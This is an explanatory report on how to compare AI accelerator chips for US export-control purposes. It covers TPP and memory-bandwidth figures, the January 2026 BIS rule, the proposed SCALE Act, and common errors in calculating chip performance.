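# How to judge whether a new AI chip is an improvement for policy purposes

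## Why AI policy needs to compare chips

Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the arithmetic performance of the company's H100 but more memory bandwidth, so which chip is better depends on the task. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and the H100 at 1,980 trillion, but the H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second to and from its memory and the H100 moves 3.35. US export rules from 2023 limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth. In *EMERGENCY POD*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode on the H20, Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, explained that Nvidia designed the chip to stay just below the limit and made its memory bandwidth as high as possible.

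Observers disagree about how useful such a chip is. In November 2023, before mass production had begun, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that it would run large language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. Tom's Hardware, looking mainly at arithmetic performance, concluded that a cut-down chip does not let Chinese firms develop AI to match American models. Both judgements could be right, since the first concerns running a finished model and the second concerns training a new one. But an official who applies a limit on hardware still has to decide whether a chip falls above or below a specific number.

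### Training a model and running it

Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, consist mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large grids called matrices. To produce an output, a computer multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another and adds up the products. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for this arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100 and the H20 are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another.

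Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds in large amounts of text or other data, and the program repeatedly measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of computing power ("compute") as a policy tool, reports that training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips.

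Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses its fixed weights to answer queries. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but answering many queries takes a lot of computing in total. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates from 2021 and 2022 that inference accounted for 60 per cent of the energy Google used for machine learning and, according to Nvidia, 80 to 90 per cent of the machine learning workload.

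Developers now also use inference to make models. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that the US controls date from a time when inference played little part in developing the most capable systems. Developers now run existing models to generate training data and to carry out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and newer models reason at length before they answer. If that is right, a chip that is good only at inference still helps its owner build a better model, and the H20's weak arithmetic is much less reassuring than Tom's Hardware took it to be.

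### What the hardware figures measure

The headline figure for any AI chip is how fast it does arithmetic, measured in operations per second on numbers with a decimal point (floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s). Data sheets give the peak rate, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle.

That peak depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) and half as many on 16-bit ones. Fewer bits hold less information, so the faster calculations contain more errors. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats in 2025 and were beginning to adopt 8-bit training. Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H20) supports formats as small as 8 bits, and its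 successor, Blackwell, supports 4-bit formats. A claim that a new chip is several times faster may therefore rest partly on a format with fewer bits that the buyer cannot yet use for the intended task.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second, can limit how fast the chip runs a language model. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits (one byte) each fills 70 of the 80 gigabytes of memory that Nvidia lists for the H100. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights again for each token. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token is roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, which would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the H100's peak 8-bit rate. The arithmetic units are therefore idle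 nearly the whole time, and a chip with ten times as many of them but the same memory bandwidth would write no faster.

Operators reduce the problem by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. This takes extra memory capacity because the chip has to store data for every conversation. Training and the opening stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's question, handle many tokens together. Each weight read from memory is then used in many multiplications, so the arithmetic rate usually limits the speed. IFP therefore treats operations per second as the main figure for training and memory bandwidth as the main one for inference. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a less sharp distinction, holding that training needs both and that bandwidth is often the more important of the two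 for inference.

The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, and no single chip could train them in a reasonable time, so the work is split across many chips that exchange partial results. Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with others each second. Nvidia's H100 and H20 both have a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second. For the H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market, Nvidia cut the bandwidth to 450 gigabytes per second but kept the arithmetic speed close to the H100's. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese users were training models on the H800 without significant trouble by late 2023. Chips with slower links can therefore still train models, and how much the links slow training depends on how the developer divides the work.

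Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real workload achieves. In the example of the 70-billion-weight model with a single user, it is about a third of one per cent. It is much higher in training, where Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its Llama 3.1 405B model. The remaining capacity is lost while the chip waits for memory or other chips, or because the software does not keep it busy. Two chips with the same peak rate can therefore complete very different amounts of work.

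### Limits on a chip, on a cluster and on a training run

Rules use these figures to limit three different things, and a comparison that suits one of them can mislead for another.

A limit on a single chip determines which products a company may sell, and to whom. The main example is category 3A090.a of the US export controls. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), it covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP, the peak arithmetic rate weighted by the bit length of the numbers) of 4,800 or more, and some chips with a lower TPP that meet a second test. The licensing policy for chips in this category can change even if the thresholds don't. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, formerly presumed that it would refuse licences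 for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips.

Buyers can make up for limits on single chips by buying more of the slower ones. IFP argues that figures per chip have limited strategic relevance wherever buyers can network the chips in similar ways, and that performance per dollar then matters more. On this view, a limit on the chip mostly raises the cost of a given amount of computing, and estimating that increase requires comparing chips.

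A limit on a stock or cluster addresses that weakness by adding up the chips' performance. BIS issued such a limit in November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million aggregate TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

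That estimate is 750 chips for both the H100 and the H200 because TPP does not take memory into account. The H200 is an H100 with better memory, including 40 per cent more memory bandwidth according to IFP, so 750 H200s would serve a popular chatbot considerably better. An older rule, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That threshold does not correspond to a definite amount of hardware unless the number format is specified. About 50,000 H100s reach it if one counts 8-bit operations, compared with about 100,000 for 16-bit operations.

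A limit on training compute applies to a model regardless of which chips trained it. The same executive order placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar threshold. Chip performance still matters because an outsider estimating the total has to multiply the number of chips by their peak rate, their utilisation and the time they ran. If the estimate of utilisation is double the true figure, the estimated total will be double too. Better chips also allow more developers to reach the threshold, so it covers a different set of companies each year even when its wording stays the same.

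### Why researchers chose compute

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for governments to regulate AI through compute rather than through its other ingredients, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. The first is that compute strongly affects what a model can do. The compute used for notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the price-performance of GPUs doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. The second is that compute is practical to govern. Large data centres are hard to hide, very few companies can make advanced chips, and the owner of a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it is public.

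The remaining practical advantage of computing power, and the one that bears on comparing chips, is that it is "easily quantified", according to Sastry and colleagues. One can count chips and measure each chip's arithmetic performance, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and bandwidth to other chips. They contrast this with human talent, where the available measures, such as citation counts, vary by field and favour older researchers. Their summary table rates compute high for quantifiability, data and algorithms medium, and talent low. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the ranking is hard to dispute, since it is easier to find out how many H100s a company owns than how good its engineers are.

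It can still be hard to say which of two chips is better. If a new chip leads on all four specifications, at the same number format, it is fairly safe to call it an improvement. But the H20 has much less arithmetic throughput than the H100, more memory bandwidth, more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and an equally fast link. Ranking the two requires deciding how much each specification counts, which requires a view about what the owner will do with the chip. On related questions, Sastry and colleagues note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised, and they recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control.

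Peak figures are easy to obtain, but useful performance varies with the workload, the software and the system around the chip. The H20 shows the effect of the workload. For software and reliability, McGuire cites the experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with the Ascend 910C, the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei when he wrote. By his account, it has 80 per cent of the H200's TPP on paper but performs only 60 per cent as well. The system sometimes matters at least as much. According to IFP, Nvidia's own tests of one demanding inference task showed the H200's utilisation falling by a factor of 3.5 as the cluster grew from 8 chips to as many as 64 with poor networking. Neither number can be assumed to hold elsewhere, because McGuire's rests on one developer's experience and Nvidia had a newer product to sell. But gaps this large could reverse a ranking based on peak figures.

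An analyst making this comparison first chooses an existing chip as a baseline, then works out peak arithmetic performance, memory and connections from the data sheets, and checks the result against benchmarks and what is known about unusual designs. This report applies the full method to the H200 and Huawei's chips, then discusses how new hardware affects training-compute thresholds and revising the rule itself.

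## Choosing what to compare the new chip with

Whether a chip counts as an improvement depends on what it is compared with. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for category 3A090.a. It has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) treats as China's best chip. But it is at least a generation behind Nvidia's own newer products. The H200 is therefore a large advance, a moderate one or a step backwards, and an official cannot tell from its data sheet which comparison matters.

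American rules and proposals have used four kinds of reference: a fixed number, a named chip, the best chip on the market, and the best chip that a rival country can make in quantity. A limit based on a fixed number or a named chip changes only when officials revise it. A limit tied to the market rises whenever Nvidia or AMD releases a better chip, and a limit tied to a rival rises when the rival's factories improve.

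### A fixed number

Phillips-Robins and Tan write that before 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, then announced that the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. The administration set a fixed performance threshold and later lowered it. Under such a limit, each new generation of American chips widens the gap between the chips Americans can buy and those China can buy, as the policy's supporters want. Chris McGuire argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that allowing H200 sales "effectively ends this policy" and could greatly speed up China's AI development.

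A fixed number is also the easiest reference to apply, because an exporter needs only the specifications of its own chip, not an estimate of what foreign factories produce. But the effect of a fixed number changes as other chips improve. If the H200 has 32 per cent more processing power than the 910C, the 910C's TPP is about 12,000, or two and a half times the 3A090.a threshold. American companies therefore need a licence to sell chips in China that are much slower than those Huawei already sells there.

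Opponents of strict limits say this hands the market to Huawei. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, compares the chip controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. According to the column, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

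Those figures show that Huawei is growing, but not that the controls are the reason. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), which defends the sales, says China would rather its companies buy domestic chips, even if those chips are less advanced. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) reports that Chinese customs authorities told agents not to let H200s in, even though Washington had agreed to the sales. So some of Huawei's growth would probably have happened under a looser American limit too.

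### A named chip

The BIS rule of January 2026 sets fixed limits that officials drew around particular products. BIS explains that the rule covers "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips", but the amended regulation itself doesn't name the H200. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its total DRAM (main memory) bandwidth, counting memory both inside and outside the chip's package, is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. If a chip reaches either limit, BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for China.

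IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that both measures matter for training. Including bandwidth also limits how far a manufacturer can offset slow arithmetic with memory bandwidth, as Nvidia did with the H20.

BIS gives AMD's MI325X as its other example of a qualifying chip. AMD lists it at 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 20,919.

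| | Limit | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | below 21,000 | 15,832 | 20,919 |
| Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | below 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | none | 141 | 256 |

The MI325X is under the TPP limit by 0.4 per cent. Peak arithmetic speed rises in proportion to clock speed, so if AMD ran the chip at 2,109 megahertz instead of 2,100, it would no longer qualify. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, so an "equivalent" can be almost a third better than the H200 on both measures. AMD marketed its chip as better than the H200. According to Data Center Dynamics' *AMD details Instinct MI325X GPU with 256GB of HBM3E*, the company claimed 1.3 times the H200's peak compute, 1.3 times its bandwidth (the figures in the table give 1.25) and 1.8 times its memory capacity.

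The most likely explanation is that BIS picked the products first and the numbers afterwards. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as fairly narrowly tailored to these two chips. CNAS found that they are also the only two chips that both the rule and the 25 per cent tariff President Trump announced the next day cover. Analysts should therefore be careful about assuming that the figures 21,000 and 6,500 reflect a technical theory of equivalence.

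It is unclear whether the rule covers chips released after BIS published it. BIS's summary says that it covers chips that were commercially available in the United States at that time, which would exclude any new chip, however slow. The paragraphs BIS added to the regulations don't repeat that condition. They would let a new chip qualify if it had enough American customers, because exports to China may not exceed half of the TPP shipped to users in the United States for the same product. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* notes that this effectively rules out models made only for China, since they have no American sales. Every shipment also has to go through an independent testing laboratory.

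Supporters of the rule base their case mainly on market share. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes an official defence that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that customers who build on one company's chips also adopt its software and find it hard to leave. Comparing against a named chip also has a practical advantage, because engineers can buy one and measure it when data sheets don't settle a dispute.

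The main objection is that the H200 is a large step up for the buyer. CNAS estimates that the volume limit would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, while China's own output in 2026 would equal about 390,000. CNAS stresses that the Chinese production figure is very uncertain. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls the policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable.

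### The best chip on the market

Officials have also defended selling chips to China by pointing to how far the chips lag behind the best American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that the administration planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. ITIF makes the same case for the H200, which uses the Hopper design from 2022. Nvidia has since moved on to Blackwell and then Rubin. Supporters argue that selling older chips earns the United States revenue and keeps Chinese developers on American products, while American companies always have something better.

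A rule based on a chip's age or rank is hard to define. CNAS dates the first commercial use of the H200 to the second quarter of 2024, roughly 18 months before President Trump announced the sales in December 2025. But the delay was more than three years if measured from the Hopper design, and less than 18 months if measured from when a better chip replaced the H200. A rank such as "fourth-best" is even less precise because it depends on how many models a company sells. Nvidia could make its third-best chip the fourth-best by adding a slightly faster top model.

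A limit of this kind also rises automatically. American buyers moved to chips more advanced than the H200 in early 2025, so an 18-month delay would have opened Blackwell to export in the second half of 2026. The administration has not taken this approach with Blackwell. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell from China, and that the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would block sales of chips of that class for at least 18 months.

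Critics' more basic objection is that a chip that is old by American standards may still be better than anything the buyer can make. The H200, for example, is better than Huawei's 910C. Phillips-Robins and Tan expect the gap to widen, because Huawei's own forecasts show its chips improving more slowly than Nvidia's. If they are right, selling China chips that are a fixed number of years behind the American frontier would give it a bigger improvement over its domestic chips each year. ITIF's argument shows that the United States would stay ahead, but it doesn't address this objection, because a sale can help the buyer catch up even if the seller keeps its lead.

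### The best chip a rival can make in quantity

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed a reference that addresses the objection. His August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) describes a "rolling technical threshold", under which the United States would sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China can produce domestically "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would compare chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and would reset the limit using a yearly intelligence assessment. A separate limit would hold China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips, to 10 per cent of America's.

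Moolenaar argues that this keeps Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without giving them much they couldn't get at home. He warned that Chinese AI will develop far faster if American technology is the benchmark instead. His letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who take the administration's preference for exports as given, also favour matching the chips that are widely available in China. They would ignore one-off prototypes, which a Chinese company could build just to raise the limit.

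The drawback is that the limit depends on facts about another country's factories. The Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, while SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated 800,000 for the same year. Phillips-Robins and Tan add that American intelligence agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that with yearly updates, one error would wrongly approve or block a whole year of orders. Wrongly approved chips would stay in use for several years after the estimate was corrected.

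### The SCALE Act clause by clause

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), or H.R. 8306. It is not law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. AIP's tracking page, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, showed no co-sponsors in June, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill in committee in August. Congressional leaders agreed in December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Eastland does not name the SCALE Act among them. The bill is still useful because it shows what a rule based on a rival's chip has to define.

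The SCALE Act would require the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to publish measures of AI hardware that include at least "total processing power", "interconnect bandwidth" and "memory capacity bandwidth". The required list omits performance density, which was in the letter. The wording is loose. Existing rules define total processing *performance*, which the bill itself uses in a later clause, and "memory capacity bandwidth" is not a standard quantity. The letter lists memory bandwidth, but the announcement of the bill, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), lists memory capacity. The MI325X is 25 per cent ahead of the H200 on memory bandwidth and about 80 per cent ahead on memory capacity.

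The Secretary would set a yearly limit no higher than 110 per cent of the performance of the rival's most capable qualifying chip, and would deny licences for any chip above it. The same limit would apply to renting out chips over the internet. The Secretary could choose a lower figure, and the bill doesn't require anyone to approve a sale below the limit.

The bill does not state whether a chip has to pass on every metric. Suppose an American chip has 70 per cent of the reference chip's processing power, the same interconnect bandwidth and 150 per cent of its memory bandwidth, which is roughly the pattern of the H20. The chip fails on memory bandwidth if each metric has its own ceiling, but passes with a score of about 107 per cent if the Secretary averages the three. The bill calls for a limit "expressed in terms of the metrics", which suggests separate ceilings, but the January 2026 rule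 is much clearer because it joins its two numbers with "and". The phrase "most capable" is similarly unclear if one Chinese chip has faster arithmetic and another has faster memory, because somebody has to decide which of them is the reference.

Under the bill, a Chinese chip would count only if its manufacturer makes it in "sustained serial production", in a volume that could meet at least 25 per cent of yearly demand for AI hardware. This keeps out prototypes. But demand is difficult to measure during a shortage, and the bill doesn't specify whether to count it in chips or in computing power. The bill also includes demand from every "entity of concern", a category that covers companies in Russia, Iran and other listed countries, and any company in which owners from those countries hold more than 10 per cent.

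Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April 2026. If those orders were all of the demand, a chip would need a volume of 500,000 to qualify. CNAS cites two forecasts of 910C production in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 300,000 would fall short, while Bloomberg's forecast of 600,000 would be enough. Huawei's reported shipment total for the first half of the year doesn't show whether the 910C qualifies, because it isn't broken down by model.

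Because the test applies to each model individually, three Chinese chips could each meet 20 per cent of demand, and together supply most of the market, without any of them qualifying. The same could happen for a year or two whenever a manufacturer moves production from an old model to a new one. If Beijing prefers its companies to buy domestic chips, it could keep American ones out by spreading production over several models.

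**Chips fabricated abroad.** A chip counts as indigenous only if a company from a country of concern designed it and a factory in China fabricated it. The bill expressly excludes Chinese designs made elsewhere. This exclusion is sensible because, without it, hardware obtained by evading the controls would help to loosen them. CNAS reports that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for its Ascend 910B. The definition does not cover foreign memory, although the SemiAnalysis forecast assumes that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output. Officials would have to decide whether a processor made in China and packaged with imported memory still counts.

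If no Chinese chip meets the production test, the Secretary must review all applications under a policy of denial. Under another clause, the limit may "in no case" be lower than in the previous period, unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it. These clauses don't conflict in the first year, since there is no earlier limit to preserve, but they might later. For example, a chip could qualify one year and lose its market share to two successors the next, leaving no chip that passes the test. The first clause would then call for a complete halt to sales, while the second can be read as keeping the previous year's limit in force, and the bill doesn't specify which prevails.

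The bar gives companies some stability, but it also makes errors last. If analysts overestimate a Chinese chip in one assessment, the inflated limit stays until the Secretary can point to a specific threat. Showing that the estimate was wrong may not be enough.

For each metric, the Secretary would presume denial if a sale would take the total hardware in countries of concern, or accessible to their companies, above 5 per cent of the hardware in the United States. This cap is half the share in Moolenaar's letter. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much computing power as China, so China alone already has between 8 and 11 per cent of the American total. Remote access and the other listed countries would add to that. An exporter might argue that its sale cannot "cause" the total to pass a level it has already passed, but the clause is clearly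 meant to restrict such sales. If these estimates are roughly right, the presumption of denial would apply to every sale from the first day, and even a chip within the 110 per cent limit would rarely get a licence.

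## Calculating peak performance from the data sheet

BIS defines total processing performance in the technical notes to category 3A090, which it rewrote in October 2023. The earlier version multiplied bits by "TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), and exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau considered publishing a guide for practitioners but decided to simplify the calculation instead. The formula is now:

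TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit

A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). Matrix arithmetic repeats this step billions of times. MacTOPS is the peak number of these computations per second, in trillions. Chip makers count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the figure on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Chips often keep the running total in a longer format, but that doesn't affect the performance calculation.

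For the H100, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the dense rates. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many, 989.5 trillion, on 16-bit numbers.
2. Multiply each rate by its bit length. Both formats give 15,832.
3. Take the highest result. Here they are equal.
4. Add up the processing units. The H100 has one logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), and the data sheet's rate covers all of it, so the TPP is 15,832.

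The two formats give the same result because the H100 works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The same is true in BIS's example, where a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

The rate is a theoretical maximum, and BIS assumes it equals the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Anyone with the data sheet can therefore check the result without running the chip. But the figure is only as accurate as the manufacturer's claim, and it doesn't reflect how much of that peak a real workload achieves.

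| Chip | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion/s) | Dense 4-bit rate (trillion/s) | TPP | TPP relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 (integers) | 1,248 (integers) | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H20 | 296 | none | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| MI325X | 2,614.9 | none | 20,919 | 1.32 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 2.27 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 3.41 |

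The A100 is from the Nvidia generation before Hopper, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips. The Blackwell rates are IFP's figures for eight-chip servers divided by eight. They agree with the TPP values in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the November 2026 rule. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because the formula leaves out memory.

### When only the 4-bit rate improves

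The B300 has 50 per cent more TPP than the B200, entirely because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. Both chips have the same 8-bit rate, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The B200's 4-bit rate is twice its 8-bit rate, so the 4-bit format also gives 36,000. The B300's 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate, so the 4-bit format gives 54,000, and BIS counts the higher result.

The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8-bit arithmetic, and it may be a worse buy for a developer who trains in 8-bit formats. IFP lists a median rental price of $35.40 for an eight-chip B200 server and $41.24 for a B300 server. At those prices, the B300 provides about 14 per cent less 8-bit arithmetic per dollar than the B200, but about 29 per cent more 4-bit arithmetic. The two servers have the same memory bandwidth.

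Whether the B300 is an advance therefore depends on how soon developers can use 4-bit arithmetic, and observers disagree about that. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* (April 2026) reports that developers are already training newer models in 4-bit formats, without naming any. IFP, writing in December 2025, knew of no flagship model trained that way. OpenAI had used a 4-bit format in training its GPT-OSS model, but some numbers in the calculations were longer than 4 bits, so the calculations had to run on the chip's 8-bit circuits. Nvidia had trained a small model of 12 billion weights in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality. IFP cites data from Epoch AI, a research group, showing that earlier formats took three to four years to become widespread. IFP gives more detail and interviewed people in the industry, so its account is better supported, though it is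 several months older.

Inference has adopted 4-bit formats faster, but much of the benefit doesn't require 4-bit arithmetic. A Hopper chip can store a model's weights in 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits for the calculation. That halves the data the chip has to read for each token, and the speed of that reading usually limits how fast it writes an answer. Blackwell's faster 4-bit circuits help mainly when the chip processes the user's question, and only if all the numbers in that calculation are in 4 bits.

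The choice of format can decide a licence application. Nvidia reportedly planned the B30A, a version of the B300, for China, but President Trump refused to allow it. According to IFP, the B30A has about half the B300's performance. Its TPP would be about 27,000, well above the limit of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule. If BIS counted only 8-bit arithmetic, the TPP would be about 18,000, which is below the limit. In 8-bit work, the B30A would be about 14 per cent faster than an H200 and slower than an MI325X, both of which qualify for case-by-case review.

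Counting 4-bit arithmetic still makes sense because chips stay in use for several years, and a limit based only on today's formats would let through hardware that becomes much more useful once software supports 4-bit formats. An analyst can address both concerns by reporting the TPP, which determines the chip's legal status, together with its dense rate in the format the buyer is likely to use.

### Errors that change the result

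Manufacturers often advertise sparse rates. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half the multiplications if a developer has set two of every four weights to zero, which doubles the advertised rate. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. BIS requires the dense figure. Using the sparse figure would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, and the chip would exceed the limit that BIS wrote with it in mind. Someone who doubles the correct dense rate again, because the formula begins with a 2, gets the same wrong answer.

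Careful analysts also make this mistake. IFP lists an eight-chip A100 server at 5 petaFLOP/s (5,000 trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, or 625 trillion per chip. Nvidia's data sheet gives 624 trillion with sparsity and 312 trillion without. IFP's figure would give a TPP of 10,000, about twice the correct value of 4,992. The error doesn't affect IFP's comparison of the H200 with Blackwell, which uses figures without sparsity.

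ChinaTalk gives the B200 "roughly 10 petaFLOPs of dense FP8 performance", which would mean a TPP of 80,000. IFP's figure is 4.5 petaFLOP/s for a B200 in an eight-chip server and 5 for the version in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Ten petaFLOP/s is the GB200's dense rate in 4-bit arithmetic and also its 8-bit rate with sparsity, so ChinaTalk probably took the number from the wrong row or column. ChinaTalk calculates that a country would need more than two billion ordinary car microcontrollers to match 100,000 Blackwells, but the correct rate gives about one billion. Its argument that such chips are irrelevant to AI still holds, but a twofold error would matter in a comparison with the H200 or a Huawei chip.

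Calculating the TPP separately for each format is a quick way to catch these errors. On most chips the results agree. If one is twice another, the analyst has probably mixed a sparse rate with a dense one. The difference can also be real, as it is on the B300, so the next step is to read the footnotes on the data sheet.

Comparisons between generations often use a different format for each chip. The GB200 performs 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, five times the H200's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, but it is only two and a half times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. According to IFP, Nvidia's claim that the GB200 runs models 30 times faster than the H200 also compares 4-bit with 8-bit work, which accounts for a factor of two. TPP corrects for format by always treating one 8-bit operation as equal to two 4-bit ones. IFP objects that they aren't equal for many AI workloads, because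 a developer who needs 8-bit numbers can't replace them with pairs of 4-bit ones.

The last common error is to count one die when the chip has several. A B200 consists of two large dies in one package, and software treats them as a single processor. BIS adds up all the processing units on the integrated circuit, and its definition of die area refers to "logic dies" in the plural. Counting only one of the B200's dies gives a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. Both are within the limits of the January 2026 rule, but the whole chip has twice as much of each and exceeds both limits. The opposite error is to mistake a server's specifications for a single chip's, which makes the result eight times too high for a typical server.

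### Performance density and the three lines

A manufacturer could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by dividing a powerful design into four smaller chips, each below the limit, and selling the buyer four times as many. BIS added a second measure in 2023 to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023).

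Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised type used in all advanced processes. It excludes memory chips and logic dies made with older, flat transistors. Nvidia gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. A quarter of an H100, sold as a separate chip, would have a TPP of only 3,958 but the same performance density.

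BIS combines the two measures to sort chips into categories 3A090.a and 3A090.b. These are the lines it published in October 2023 for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
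| 1,600 to below 2,400 | neither | neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| below 1,600 | neither | neither | neither | neither |

The quarter-size H100 falls into 3A090.a because of its density. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall into neither category, so the density measure makes it harder, but not impossible, to avoid the controls by splitting a chip. The buyer would need ten of these chips, each with its own memory and connections, to replace one H100.

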